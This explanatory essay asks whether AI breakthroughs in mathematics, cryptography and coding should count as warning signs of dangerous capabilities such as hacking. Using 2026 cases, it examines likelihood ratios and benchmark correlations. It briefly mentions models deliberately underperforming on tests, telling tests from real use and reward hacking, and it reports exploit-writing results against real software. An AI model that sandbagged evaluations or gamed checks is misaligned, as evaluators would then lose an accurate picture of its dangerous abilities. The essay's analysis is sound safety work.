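# Treating beneficial AI breakthroughs as warning signs of dangerous capability

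## Why a good result might be a warning

Some people who study AI risk treat a welcome achievement by an AI system, such as a proof or a drug candidate, as evidence that the system could also do serious harm. They reason that the skill behind the achievement has other uses, or that the achievement came sooner than anyone had planned for. Others think such results are poor evidence of danger. The disagreement matters because AI companies and governments must decide which observations should prompt precautions.

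A 2026 case illustrates this reasoning. On May 20, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. The company described the model as general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics. Two days later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that campaigns for a worldwide halt to the development of the most capable AI, published a memo titled *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities*. Most of the memo is about hacking and AI systems that do AI research, rather than the proof itself.

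According to MIRI, beneficial breakthroughs and dangerous capabilities are linked because AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, do best in fields where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and cybersecurity. MIRI's example is Claude Mythos, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic that found thousands of vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it considered it too dangerous. MIRI adds that AI research also produces many outputs that are easy to check, and that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic already say they make only the high-level decisions and leave most of the coding to AI. The memo then moves quickly to the race between companies, experts' warnings of human extinction, and calls for international restrictions.

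The proof supports this warning less than the memo's title suggests. The evidence about hacking comes from Mythos, a different model from a different company, and doesn't depend on the Erdős proof. The proof adds one more instance of a trend, in which a model not built for mathematics kept a long, original argument coherent to the end. MIRI also held its conclusion well before the proof. Its June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), describes the institute's work since 2024 as informing policymakers and the public about the risks of advanced AI and the need for a global halt. Yet OpenAI, whose interests are opposed to MIRI's, drew much the same inference from the proof. Its announcement closes by predicting a serious role for AI in the creative parts of research, "most importantly AI research itself", and by stressing the urgency of aligning very intelligent systems, which means getting them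 to do what people intend. OpenAI disagrees with MIRI about what follows, writing that people will still choose the problems and interpret the results, and that their expertise will become more valuable.

The most visible of these results are mathematics papers that AI systems produce unassisted, meaning that no person supplied ideas or corrections between setting the problem and receiving the finished result. People still helped a good deal beforehand by giving the models both the problems and the history of earlier work on them, as the astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026) points out in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, according to *The Industrialization of Noise*, a hostile essay by DeMillo and Lipton (2026).

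The same question arises with large algorithmic speedups. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for a computing task, and a speedup is a new procedure that needs fewer steps than the previous best. To find the duplicates in a list of a million names, a computer could compare every name with every other, which takes about half a trillion comparisons. Sorting the list first reduces this to about twenty million, and the gap widens as the list grows. Finally, new scientific findings are claims about the physical world, such as that a certain molecule slows a disease. Someone usually has to run an experiment to find out whether such a claim is true.

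All of these would once have been simply good news. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Mark Braverman (2026) discusses recent AI proofs, including one of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on the prime numbers. He writes that advances on this scale normally bring straightforward excitement, but that researchers now feel a mix of fascination and unease. Much of that unease is about the future of mathematics as a profession. Catastrophic harm is a separate worry with its own terminology.

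### Thresholds, tests and unreleased models

A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to catastrophic harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. The ability to automate AI research also counts, although it injures nobody directly. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), once AI agents can do a company's internal research, competition may push the company to hand them most of its software research, and capabilities may then advance very rapidly.

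Developers and outside testers run dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a model has a particular dangerous capability. For example, they might give the model a copy of real software and ask it to find a way in. These evaluations have fixed tasks, a fixed budget and a record of failures. A breakthrough is much messier evidence, because the public hears about it only because it succeeded. The same gap exists within mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom object that headline solutions fall short of a systematic study. They gave five AI systems the same 68 open Erdős problems, with no human guidance and $300 to spend on each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them. Anyone who had read only that year's announcements would probably have guessed higher, though a bigger budget might well have raised the score.

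Companies state what they will do about dangerous capabilities in a safety framework, a published policy on assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. These policies center on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must take stated precautions. Some companies add an early warning threshold, a lower level that a model should reach first, so that there is time to prepare. Both kinds of threshold rest on if-then commitments, in which a company promises to take a stated precaution if someone observes a stated capability. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* follows this pattern, with two thresholds for the automation of AI research, recommendations for each, and measurable indicators to justify acting on them. If a company tests for a capability too late or too seldom, a model can have it before anyone observes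 it, and the company won't take the precaution. A surprising proof might help here as a warning sign, an observation that makes a dangerous capability more likely than it seemed before and so gives a reason to test again.

Outsiders are badly placed to do that testing because many of the striking results come from models that companies use internally but have not released to the public. Quanta Magazine (2026) noted that the model that settled the unit distance problem was unreleased. The public therefore hears about a result before anyone outside the company can examine the model that produced it. When OpenAI released its October manuscripts, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) complained in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the company had disclosed nothing about the model's architecture, its training or how often it had failed.

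A mathematical proof is easier to check than the AI system that produced it. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. Proof assistants are programs, built by human experts, that check the logic of a very precisely written proof line by line, as the mathematician Emily Riehl explains in Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete?*. A successful check shows that the theorem follows as stated, but not how many attempts the AI system needed, how much human guidance it had, or what else it can do.

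### Harm, ability and pace

People who call a breakthrough alarming may mean quite different things by it, and they often slide from one to another.

People who call a good result a warning may mean that the result is itself harmful. This is plainly false for the unit distance proof, since nobody can hurt anyone with an arrangement of points, but it has a real chance of being true for a result in cryptography. *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* (benwr, 2026) explains that most methods of keeping messages secret depend on problems that are easy to pose and seem hard to solve. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard in the way secrecy requires. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product is difficult as far as anyone knows, but a clever enough algorithm would suddenly make it easy.

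This seemed to happen in November 2026, when Anthropic published an attack on certain lattice problems, the mathematical basis of some encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reported that unreleased Claude models had found the attack. However, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), by a group of cryptographers, judged that against current American standards the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. It also needs a large quantum computer. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing, called the attack a huge development in code-breaking but no imminent danger to current encryption, and warned that researchers often improve such algorithms. The US National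 Security Agency issued an advisory within days, but according to *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026), by the commentator Zvi, the agency was responding to separate findings that OpenAI and Anthropic had not made public. If that is right, the published attack was less worrying than the unpublished findings.

More often, the claim is that a result shows an ability that could do harm. MIRI argues this, and even a harmless theorem can support the argument if the skill carries over from proving theorems to, for example, breaking into a network. OpenAI says the skill does carry over, though it has beneficial uses in mind. It writes that a model that can keep a complicated argument coherent and connect distant areas of knowledge will be useful in biology, physics, engineering and medicine. OpenAI has a commercial reason to believe this, but anyone who accepts that the skill will help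 with useful biology needs to explain why it wouldn't also help with harmful biology.

Or people may mean that progress is faster than safety plans assume. In that case, the date of the theorem matters much more than its content. Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away, according to his *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). By November, after three months of debate and watching AI advance in fields where answers are easy to verify, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. There is little dispute about the pace in mathematics itself. In September, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, declared that AI models had improved dramatically over a few months and could now solve major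 open problems in many fields. Terence Tao published their declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The signatories meant it as a criticism of the AI companies, so they had no reason to overstate the models' abilities.

However, a single result is weak evidence of pace. *Dumbo Could Already Fly*, a May essay from The Intrinsic Perspective, argued that to show a new model is a step up, a company has to show that its older models could not have done the same. Otherwise the success might come from trying many Erdős problems until the model solved one, from something unusually easy about that problem, or from better prompting. The essay's title refers to the possibility that a model already in use could find the counterexample. If it could, May 2026 marks no leap and the argument from pace loses most of its force, but the argument from ability is, if anything, stronger,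 because more people already have access to that skill than the announcement implied.

The three claims also call for different responses. If the result itself is harmful, the urgent questions are how to publish it and how to repair whatever it breaks. If the result is evidence of an ability, that is a reason to test the model. If progress is faster than planned for, a company may have to take its precautions earlier, even if every test so far has been reassuring.

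### Old predictions and the special case of mathematics

In early September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Problems, each of which carried a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. A week later, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalled how he and other computer scientists had talked about an AI takeover twenty years earlier. They thought it wildly implausible that a self-improving superintelligence would emerge from a hacker's basement without notice. They expected many warning signs first. AI agents would break out of containment and conspire to hack websites, then AI would begin to solve major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Problems, and that would be "the time to panic".

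Aaronson thinks AI has now met the sceptics' old criterion, and that they have responded by changing it. By his account, they now say that of course AI can escape its containment or solve a Millennium Problem, that nobody ever denied it, and that they will reconsider when AI does the next thing. Aaronson, who admits he was wrong about what the greatest challenge facing civilization would be, proposes asking whether the news of the past few weeks, if sent back twenty years, would have looked like the beginning of a Singularity, the point at which AI progress outpaces human prediction. He thinks the only honest answer is yes, and that nobody may now retract the old criterion.

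The argument has force because the sceptics named the sign before they could have chosen it to suit a conclusion. One weakness is that the old criterion is a paraphrase, from memory, of the sort of thing people would say, and nobody staked anything on it. People can also have good reasons to drop a criterion. Many once supposed that a machine would need something like general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. When a machine won without it, they learned that chess did not require it. Aaronson's list also mixes evidence of different strengths. An AI agent that breaks out of containment and attacks websites is direct evidence of danger, while a proof is indirect evidence at best, so it is fair to ask how much of the alarm the proof would justify by itself.

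Frank also compares mathematics to chess. He argues that mathematics exists entirely within the formal rules of logic, as chess does within the rules for moving pieces, so machines that are good at applying rules step by step were always going to do well at it. The rest of science depends on experiments in a messy physical world, and he thinks success in mathematics implies almost nothing about success there, let alone about superintelligence or human extinction. He regards talk of superintelligence and extinction as a distraction from dangers he finds more real, such as job losses and unsafe programs.

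In a personal blog post, *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, Jay Kruer (2026) argues that AI agents need a rigorous specification of what counts as success. Without one, they are prone to reward hacking, which means satisfying the letter of a test while missing its purpose. A theorem is already such a specification, since mathematicians have gone over the statement for decades and experts designed Lean to be hard to fool. In most other work, a good specification is expensive, few people can write one, and small changes to a familiar task can make a model fail outright. Pure mathematics is therefore the best case for AI agents, so their success there is a poor guide to how they will do elsewhere. Marcus writes that the system behind the October results could be a real step toward general AI or a clever use of Lean with "no generality whatsoever", and that OpenAI had disclosed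 too little for anyone to tell.

MIRI and Kruer disagree less than they seem to, since both hold that AI does best where success is easy to check. Kruer infers that models still need laborious supervision in most jobs, while MIRI infers that hacking and much of AI research are within reach. Both could be right. Kruer mentions working attacks on the FreeBSD operating system as one of the shows of force that mislead people about how independent the models are, but a criminal who has to supervise a model closely can still do damage with it. Frank's argument has a similar gap. A computer program follows exact rules, and an intruder often learns at once whether an attack has worked, so hacking may resemble mathematics more than laboratory science. Biological weapons are a harder case for MIRI's side, because somebody has to make them out of living material, in the messy world that Frank describes.

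## How to reason from a good result to a dangerous ability

Bayes's rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives the amount by which an observation should change a belief. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain dangerous capability, the odds are 1 to 4: one chance that it has the capability against four that it doesn't. To take account of a new observation, multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the model has the capability than if it lacks it:

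new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the capability is breaking into a well-defended computer network, and the model has just proved an open theorem. If 40% of models that can break in would have managed the proof, and only 10% of models that can't, the likelihood ratio is 4. Starting odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) then become 4 to 4 (50%). If the proof was easier, so that 60% of the models that can break in would have managed it and 50% of the others, the ratio is 1.2. The odds then become 1.2 to 4, which is only a 23% chance.

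The calculation depends on how often a model with no talent for intrusion would also have produced the proof, and only indirectly on how impressive the proof is. Frank, who thinks mathematics suits machines much as chess does, would presumably say such a model would often produce it, and put the ratio close to 1. MIRI would put the ratio well above 1. Nobody has measured the ratio for any real theorem, so both estimates are judgments, but writing down a ratio at least shows where two people disagree.

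How much a breakthrough should change an estimate also depends on the starting odds. If testers have already watched a model write working attacks, the chance that it can hack may be 95%, or 19 to 1. A likelihood ratio of 4 raises that to 76 to 1, just under 99%, and hardly anyone would act differently. A breakthrough is therefore most informative about a model that no outsider has tested, or about an ability that has no good test.

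A second result from the same model usually adds less evidence than the first. Suppose that 80% of models that can break into networks have strong mathematical skill, compared with 20% of models that can't. A model with the skill has a 50% chance of solving any given open problem, and a model without it has no chance. The probability of a first proof is again 40% if the model can break into networks and 10% if it can't, so the proof raises the chance that it can from 20% to 50%. The first proof also shows that the model has the mathematical skill, so the probability of a second proof is 50% whether or not the model can break into networks. The second proof therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the chance at 50%. Multiplying the odds by 4 again would wrongly give 80%.

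Real cases are less extreme, because a first success may be luck and a second makes luck less likely. Still, the 372 open problems in OpenAI's October release amount to far fewer than 372 separate warnings. A success of a quite different kind would add more evidence, because mathematical skill alone wouldn't explain it.

### Skills with two uses

A likelihood ratio well above 1 needs a reason. The simplest is that the beneficial task and the dangerous one use the same skill. Software is the clearest case, because anyone who wants to repair or exploit a flaw in a program must first work out what the code actually does.

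Claude Mythos Preview, the model that MIRI mentions, is the best-known example. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a joint effort with Apple, Google, Microsoft and others to use the model to repair important software before attackers got similar tools. In a few weeks, the model had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, nearly all of them without human steering. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June, the roughly 50 initial partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws.

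An attacker also needs an exploit, which is a way of using a known flaw to do something unauthorized. The ability to write exploits improved abruptly from one model to the next. Claw Times reported that Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, had produced two working exploits for part of the Firefox browser in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Outside groups also found improvements. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the model as a step up over earlier ones, with the larger gains in simulated attacks that take many steps. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen hacking benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in writing exploits.

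Anthropic says that it did not explicitly train the model to have these hacking skills, and that they emerged "as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". It explains elsewhere that a model that can deeply understand and modify complex software can also find its vulnerabilities. If so, an observer who saw only the model's useful coding work would have had good reason to suspect that it could also hack. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks. This is a stronger claim than Anthropic's, because a large collection of code will contain a good deal about security whether or not anyone intends it.

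This case supports a link from coding to hacking much better than one from mathematics to hacking. Mathematical and hacking ability did rise together in Mythos Preview. It scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the strongest high school students, while Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%, according to the security company Adaptive Security. But OpenAI's best model at the time scored 95.2%, and Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that attacks its own models to find weaknesses, expected other companies to need six to eighteen months to ship anything comparable at hacking. If Graham was right, two models less than three points apart in mathematics were far apart in hacking. However, he may have overrated Anthropic's lead, and a test on which both models score over 95% can't separate them well.

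Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, later ran something close to an experiment on the same question. On October 23, 2026, it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) recounts that Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws during training. The company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security exercises among the tasks the model practiced by trial and error. It removed both, kept the ordinary coding tasks, and compared the result with a version trained without the cuts.

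The comparison used Moonshot's own test, which covered recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the target run code of the attacker's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

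The model failed twice as often after the cuts, but it kept about five-sixths of its improvement over K3. Most of the new hacking ability therefore seems to have come from training that Moonshot wanted for other reasons, as people who treat useful coding skill as a warning would predict. But this result may overstate the importance of the general training. K3.1 Pro builds on K3, and Moonshot removed material only from the later stages of training, so the new model presumably kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. The filter may also have missed some material.

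The test also covers only part of an attack, because someone else had already found the flaws. Finding new ones, as Mythos Preview did, is a separate skill. Neither case involves a theorem. A proof in Lean is a kind of computer program, and looking for a gap in an argument is somewhat like looking for a flaw in code. These similarities are reason enough to test a model that proves theorems for the ability to attack software, but proving theorems is much less like attacking software than repairing software is.

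### Whether abilities rise together

Even if a proof and an attack share no particular skill, both might depend on a general ability, like the one that helps some people do well in every subject at school. In that case, success at any hard task would be some evidence of ability at every other hard task.

To look for a general ability, researchers rank the same models on two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and calculate how closely the rankings agree. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical, and 0 means one ranking doesn't help predict the other. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models through 56 benchmarks and found much the same for tests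 of ability. Rankings on tests meant to measure different things, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as rankings on tests of the same thing.

Much of the agreement in these figures may come from differences in the models' release dates, so the figures may support the inference less strongly than they appear to. Epoch AI points out that some of its benchmarks include models from 2019 to 2025. Models that far apart in time will rank in the same order on almost any test, as a six-year-old and a sixteen-year-old would. If release dates explained all the agreement, then someone who already knew that a model was new would learn nothing about its hacking ability from the theorem it proved, and the likelihood ratio would be 1. It is more helpful to compare models of about the same age, but those comparisons include few models.

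Epoch AI also combines benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability. Each benchmark has a difficulty, and a slope that sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. The expected score, as Epoch AI defines it, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

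When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, then rescales them so that the older model Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

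The index currently draws on 41 benchmarks. It can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the method, proposes using it to detect sudden accelerations in AI progress, including any caused by AI doing AI research. Companies use it in a similar way. For example, Anthropic included a trajectory on such an index in its evaluations of how independently Mythos Preview could work.

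But the index assumes much of what someone making this inference needs to prove. It gives each model a single capability score, so a model that is very good at proofs but bad at hacking would show up only as a poor fit to the data. Epoch AI itself warns that a highly specialized model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. A model can also rise on the index and still be too weak to do harm. The index would help most if someone placed hacking tests on the same scale and checked how well they fit.

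Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. In what it calls a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs apparently unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it gets a model that is better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. The scores would look much alike in both worlds. In the deep world, a surprising proof by a model is a serious warning of dangerous ability. In the contingent world, it mainly shows that the company worked hard on mathematics, and evaluators would still need to find out whether it has also been working on anything dangerous.

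The essay finds some evidence for each. It uses a statistical method to find the weighted mix of benchmarks that best accounts for the differences between models. This produced one large component, which accounted for about half the variation and in which every benchmark counted positively. The next component, which was barely distinguishable from noise, separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. They were strong at working as agents but not exceptional at advanced mathematics, apparently because Anthropic had concentrated on coding. This makes it harder to infer hacking ability from skill at proofs, because for a time the company with the best models for agentic coding wasn't the one with the best models for mathematics.

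Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used the same kind of analysis to track the general component over time. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. The share fell to 64% after September 2024, when companies began to release models that reason at length before they answer. Scores on tests that reward a long search for an answer had started to diverge from scores on tests that reward broad knowledge. If this is right, general ability became a poorer guide to specific abilities just as models that can prove theorems arrived. However, the first figure rests on eight models and the second on four, and Krakauer calls the statistical conclusions provisional. Even 64% is more than the 40–60% that psychologists usually find for general intelligence in people.

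A single model's abilities can be very uneven. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, calls AI performance "jagged" because leading systems answer expert-level science questions yet struggle to count the objects in a picture. Kimi K3's hacking ability was also uneven. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, ahead of the previous best open-weight model at 24%, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But it never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

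The Decoder suggested that the result fits an accusation by Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, that Moonshot improved K3 by training it on the best outputs of Fable, an Anthropic model. A model trained this way might well imitate what those outputs cover and lag behind elsewhere. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the possibility is a reason to ask how a model acquired a skill before treating that skill as a sign of others.

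The gap did not last, though. K3.1 Pro came out about three months after K3 and scored more than twice as high on Moonshot's test. The two governments used a different test, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a company that had expected K3's successor to be weak because K3 was would have been wrong. Overall, the correlations justify a modest likelihood ratio, probably nearer 1.2 than 4 for a model already known to be new and well funded.

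### Long effort and many agents

A breakthrough may also show how a system approaches problems. To prove a hard theorem, a model has to pursue a goal for a long time without help, notice when an approach has failed, and keep track of what it has already tried. These habits are not specific to mathematics, and an intruder also needs them to break into a computer system.

One of the tests that the British and American institutes gave Kimi K3 shows how much an attack depends on such persistence. It is a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps in sequence, which UK AISI and CAISI estimate would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Most of the steps are unremarkable, but an attacker who does one brilliantly and then loses track of what comes next won't take over the network. On average, K3 reached step 17, and the best American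 models reached 28.5.

Useful work can require the same sustained effort as a long attack. Moonshot had K3.1 Pro build a simulation of a walking human body. Over 167 rounds of work, the model improved the figure from one that collapsed within seconds to one that walked for 11.2 seconds. According to Maier, it also found and corrected 36 errors in the calculations for the shoulder muscles. This is only an anecdote, and Moonshot chose it. But the same model solved 81% of the exploit tasks, and someone who knew only about the walking figure would have had some reason to expect that it could carry out a long attack.

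METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this kind of endurance by how long human testers take to finish the tasks that a model can complete. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this time doubled every four months in METR's original measurements. A long proof adds a data point to a trend that was already steep, so its likelihood ratio depends on whether the proof exceeds what the trend predicted.

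Some AI systems set many agents to work on one problem. When such a system proves a theorem, the success of this approach may matter more for hacking than the theorem's content, because a search for software flaws is easy to divide among agents that each check a different part of the code. However, the success may be due to the surrounding software and computing power rather than the model. A criminal who rents access to the model won't have these unless the company sells them too.

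Habits also carry over less well where mistakes have serious consequences. A model can try a thousand bad ideas for a proof without harm, but a failed attempt in a real network may set off an alarm and end the attack. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a path to the end. In those respects it is closer to mathematics than most real targets are, which may be one reason models do well at it.

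### A lower bound on ability

Inferring hacking ability from a good result is useful even when a company can test for it directly, because a low test score is ambiguous. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. The model may also be underperforming deliberately. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

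A real achievement sets a lower bound on a model's ability. If a model has proved a theorem, it can prove that theorem, even if a weak prompt or deliberate failure lowers its score on some other test. A single success among many failures also sets a lower bound. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on "The Last Ones" in only one of ten attempts, and on average it completed 17 steps, about half of the attack. The one complete run still shows that it can attack a small, poorly defended network from beginning to end.

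A result sets a lower bound only on the skill that the model used to produce it. The flaws that Mythos Preview found set a lower bound on its hacking ability. A theorem sets one on mathematical ability, so any conclusion about hacking still needs one of the links above. If people helped, the bound applies to what the model and its helpers can do together.

A breakthrough can still show that a test was unreliable. Suppose a company's own tests rate a model as mediocre at mathematics, and the model then proves something that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Either the tests were too weak or the model was holding back. Both explanations would also be reasons to doubt a reassuringly low hacking score that the same team obtained with similar methods and a similar budget. This may be the most practical way to use a theorem as a warning sign, and it works even if mathematics and hacking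 have nothing in common. A safety team with a budget as small as Adamczewski and Bloom's should hesitate to treat its result as the most the model can do.

The absence of a breakthrough is only weak evidence that a model lacks the dangerous capability. Most models never settle a famous problem, often because nobody has asked them to or because the attempt would cost too much. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has the capability, and that its chance of producing a celebrated proof in a given year is 4% if it does and 1% if it doesn't. A proof would have a likelihood ratio of 4. A year without one has a ratio of 96 to 99, which lowers the chance of the capability only from 20% to about 19.5%. A company that treats breakthroughs as warnings therefore can't conclude from a year without one that its model is safe.

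### Harms that no program can check

The main objection is that a string of theorems proved by AI shows that training works where a computer can check the results, but is weak evidence of ability at other tasks. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, which means letting a model try a task many times and reinforcing whatever earns a good score. This works best when a computer can do the scoring, as it can for a Lean proof or a piece of code. No comparable check can determine whether a political message will change voters' minds, and many harms are similarly hard to score.

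Recent measurements support the objection. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer tasks and more tasks that require judgment. In one task, AI models designed new tests of AI models, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reported. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has taken part in earlier surveys of AI risk, was not surprised that the models fell short on open-ended work.

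Persuasion is a harm with no automatic checker, and it doesn't seem to follow general ability closely. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, a 2026 review and study of how researchers measure persuasion, describes a large experiment with human participants in which bigger models were more persuasive, but most of their advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for simple things like staying on topic. It also describes a study in which Zaman and colleagues put six models into six settings and recorded how often each one manipulated people. The rankings in different settings had an average correlation of 0.055, so a model's rank in one setting predicted almost nothing about its rank in another. That study measured how often models manipulate people, not how well they could do it if asked. Still, since manipulation in one setting is such a poor predictor of manipulation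 in another, it would be rash to infer much about it from a theorem.

MIRI replies that hacking and much of AI research have checkers too, and it is plainly right about hacking. A computer can record whether an exploit runs the attacker's code on the target. Moonshot's training included security exercises of that general kind, and the model's ability rose steadily as the training grew. If AI improves fastest where a computer can score the answers, hacking is one area where outsiders should expect rapid improvement, and a theorem proved by AI is some evidence that the method is working.

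The reply is only partly right for AI research, because a computer can measure how quickly a model trains but not whether a research direction is worth a year of work. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model in the Mythos line, and judged it a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Much of the evidence came from an exercise in training a small language model quickly. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

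Parts of hacking lack a checker too. An intruder may not learn for weeks whether anyone noticed the attack. Staying hidden inside a hospital's network, or choosing the target where an attack would do the most damage, takes the kind of judgment that METR's newer tasks were meant to test.

So the objection narrows the inference but doesn't refute it. The same proof can have a likelihood ratio well above 1 for writing exploits, a smaller one for running a long and secret intrusion, and one close to 1 for manipulating voters. Anyone who calls a theorem a warning should say which harm it warns of, and how a model practising that harm would find out whether it had succeeded.

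## Mathematics papers: what "unassisted" and "accepted" show

A theorem is good evidence about a model only if the model did most of the work and the proof is right. Companies and journalists tend to report the first condition with words like "unassisted" or "autonomous", and the second with "accepted" or "verified". Each word combines several facts, and the best-known results of 2026 differ widely on them.

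### Who did the work

In February 2026, Google described Aletheia, an AI agent that had produced the mathematics of a research paper without human intervention. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. One component writes a solution in ordinary mathematical prose, a second looks for errors and a third makes revisions. The cycle repeats until the second component approves the answer or the attempts run out. Aletheia found a general way to calculate eigenweights, which are constants in a branch of number theory. It used methods from another field that were unfamiliar to the mathematicians who had raised the question.

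"Without human intervention" describes only the mathematics. People supplied the question, which came out of earlier work by Feng and two colleagues, and wrote the final paper, on the principle that only a person can take responsibility for its contents. People also picked this result from a larger effort in which Aletheia made no progress by itself on most of the research problems. Feng and colleagues class the result as "essentially autonomous", which seems fair, since the hard part was the calculation. But another result with the same label might have involved far more help.

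To see how much help a model had, one can ask:

- Who chose the problem? An expert can pick one that suits the model.
- Who wrote the prompt? It may contain only the question, or also a hint about the method.
- How many attempts did the model make, and on how many problems?
- How much computing did it use?
- Who selected the successful output, and did anyone correct it?
- Who wrote up the result?

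Reporting only a system's successes can give a misleading impression of its ability if the number of attempts is left out. In December 2025, Google's team ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. It returned 212 answers as potentially correct, and mathematicians were able to grade 200 of them. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but 50 of those 63 answered a misreading of the question, often one that made it trivial. The other 13 correctly answered the intended question, which is just under 2% of the 700 problems. Nine of those 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, leaving four that did not.

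OpenAI's October release had a better success rate. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) says the company posed about 4,000 open problems and reported results on 372, or 9%. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of the problems posed. Marcus had complained that the company did not disclose how often its model failed, but OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* does mention statistics on the number of problems attempted. The company had disclosed less in August, when it published ten results from an internal version of Astra. Willison (2026) noted that it did not say how many problems it had spent money on without the model solving them.

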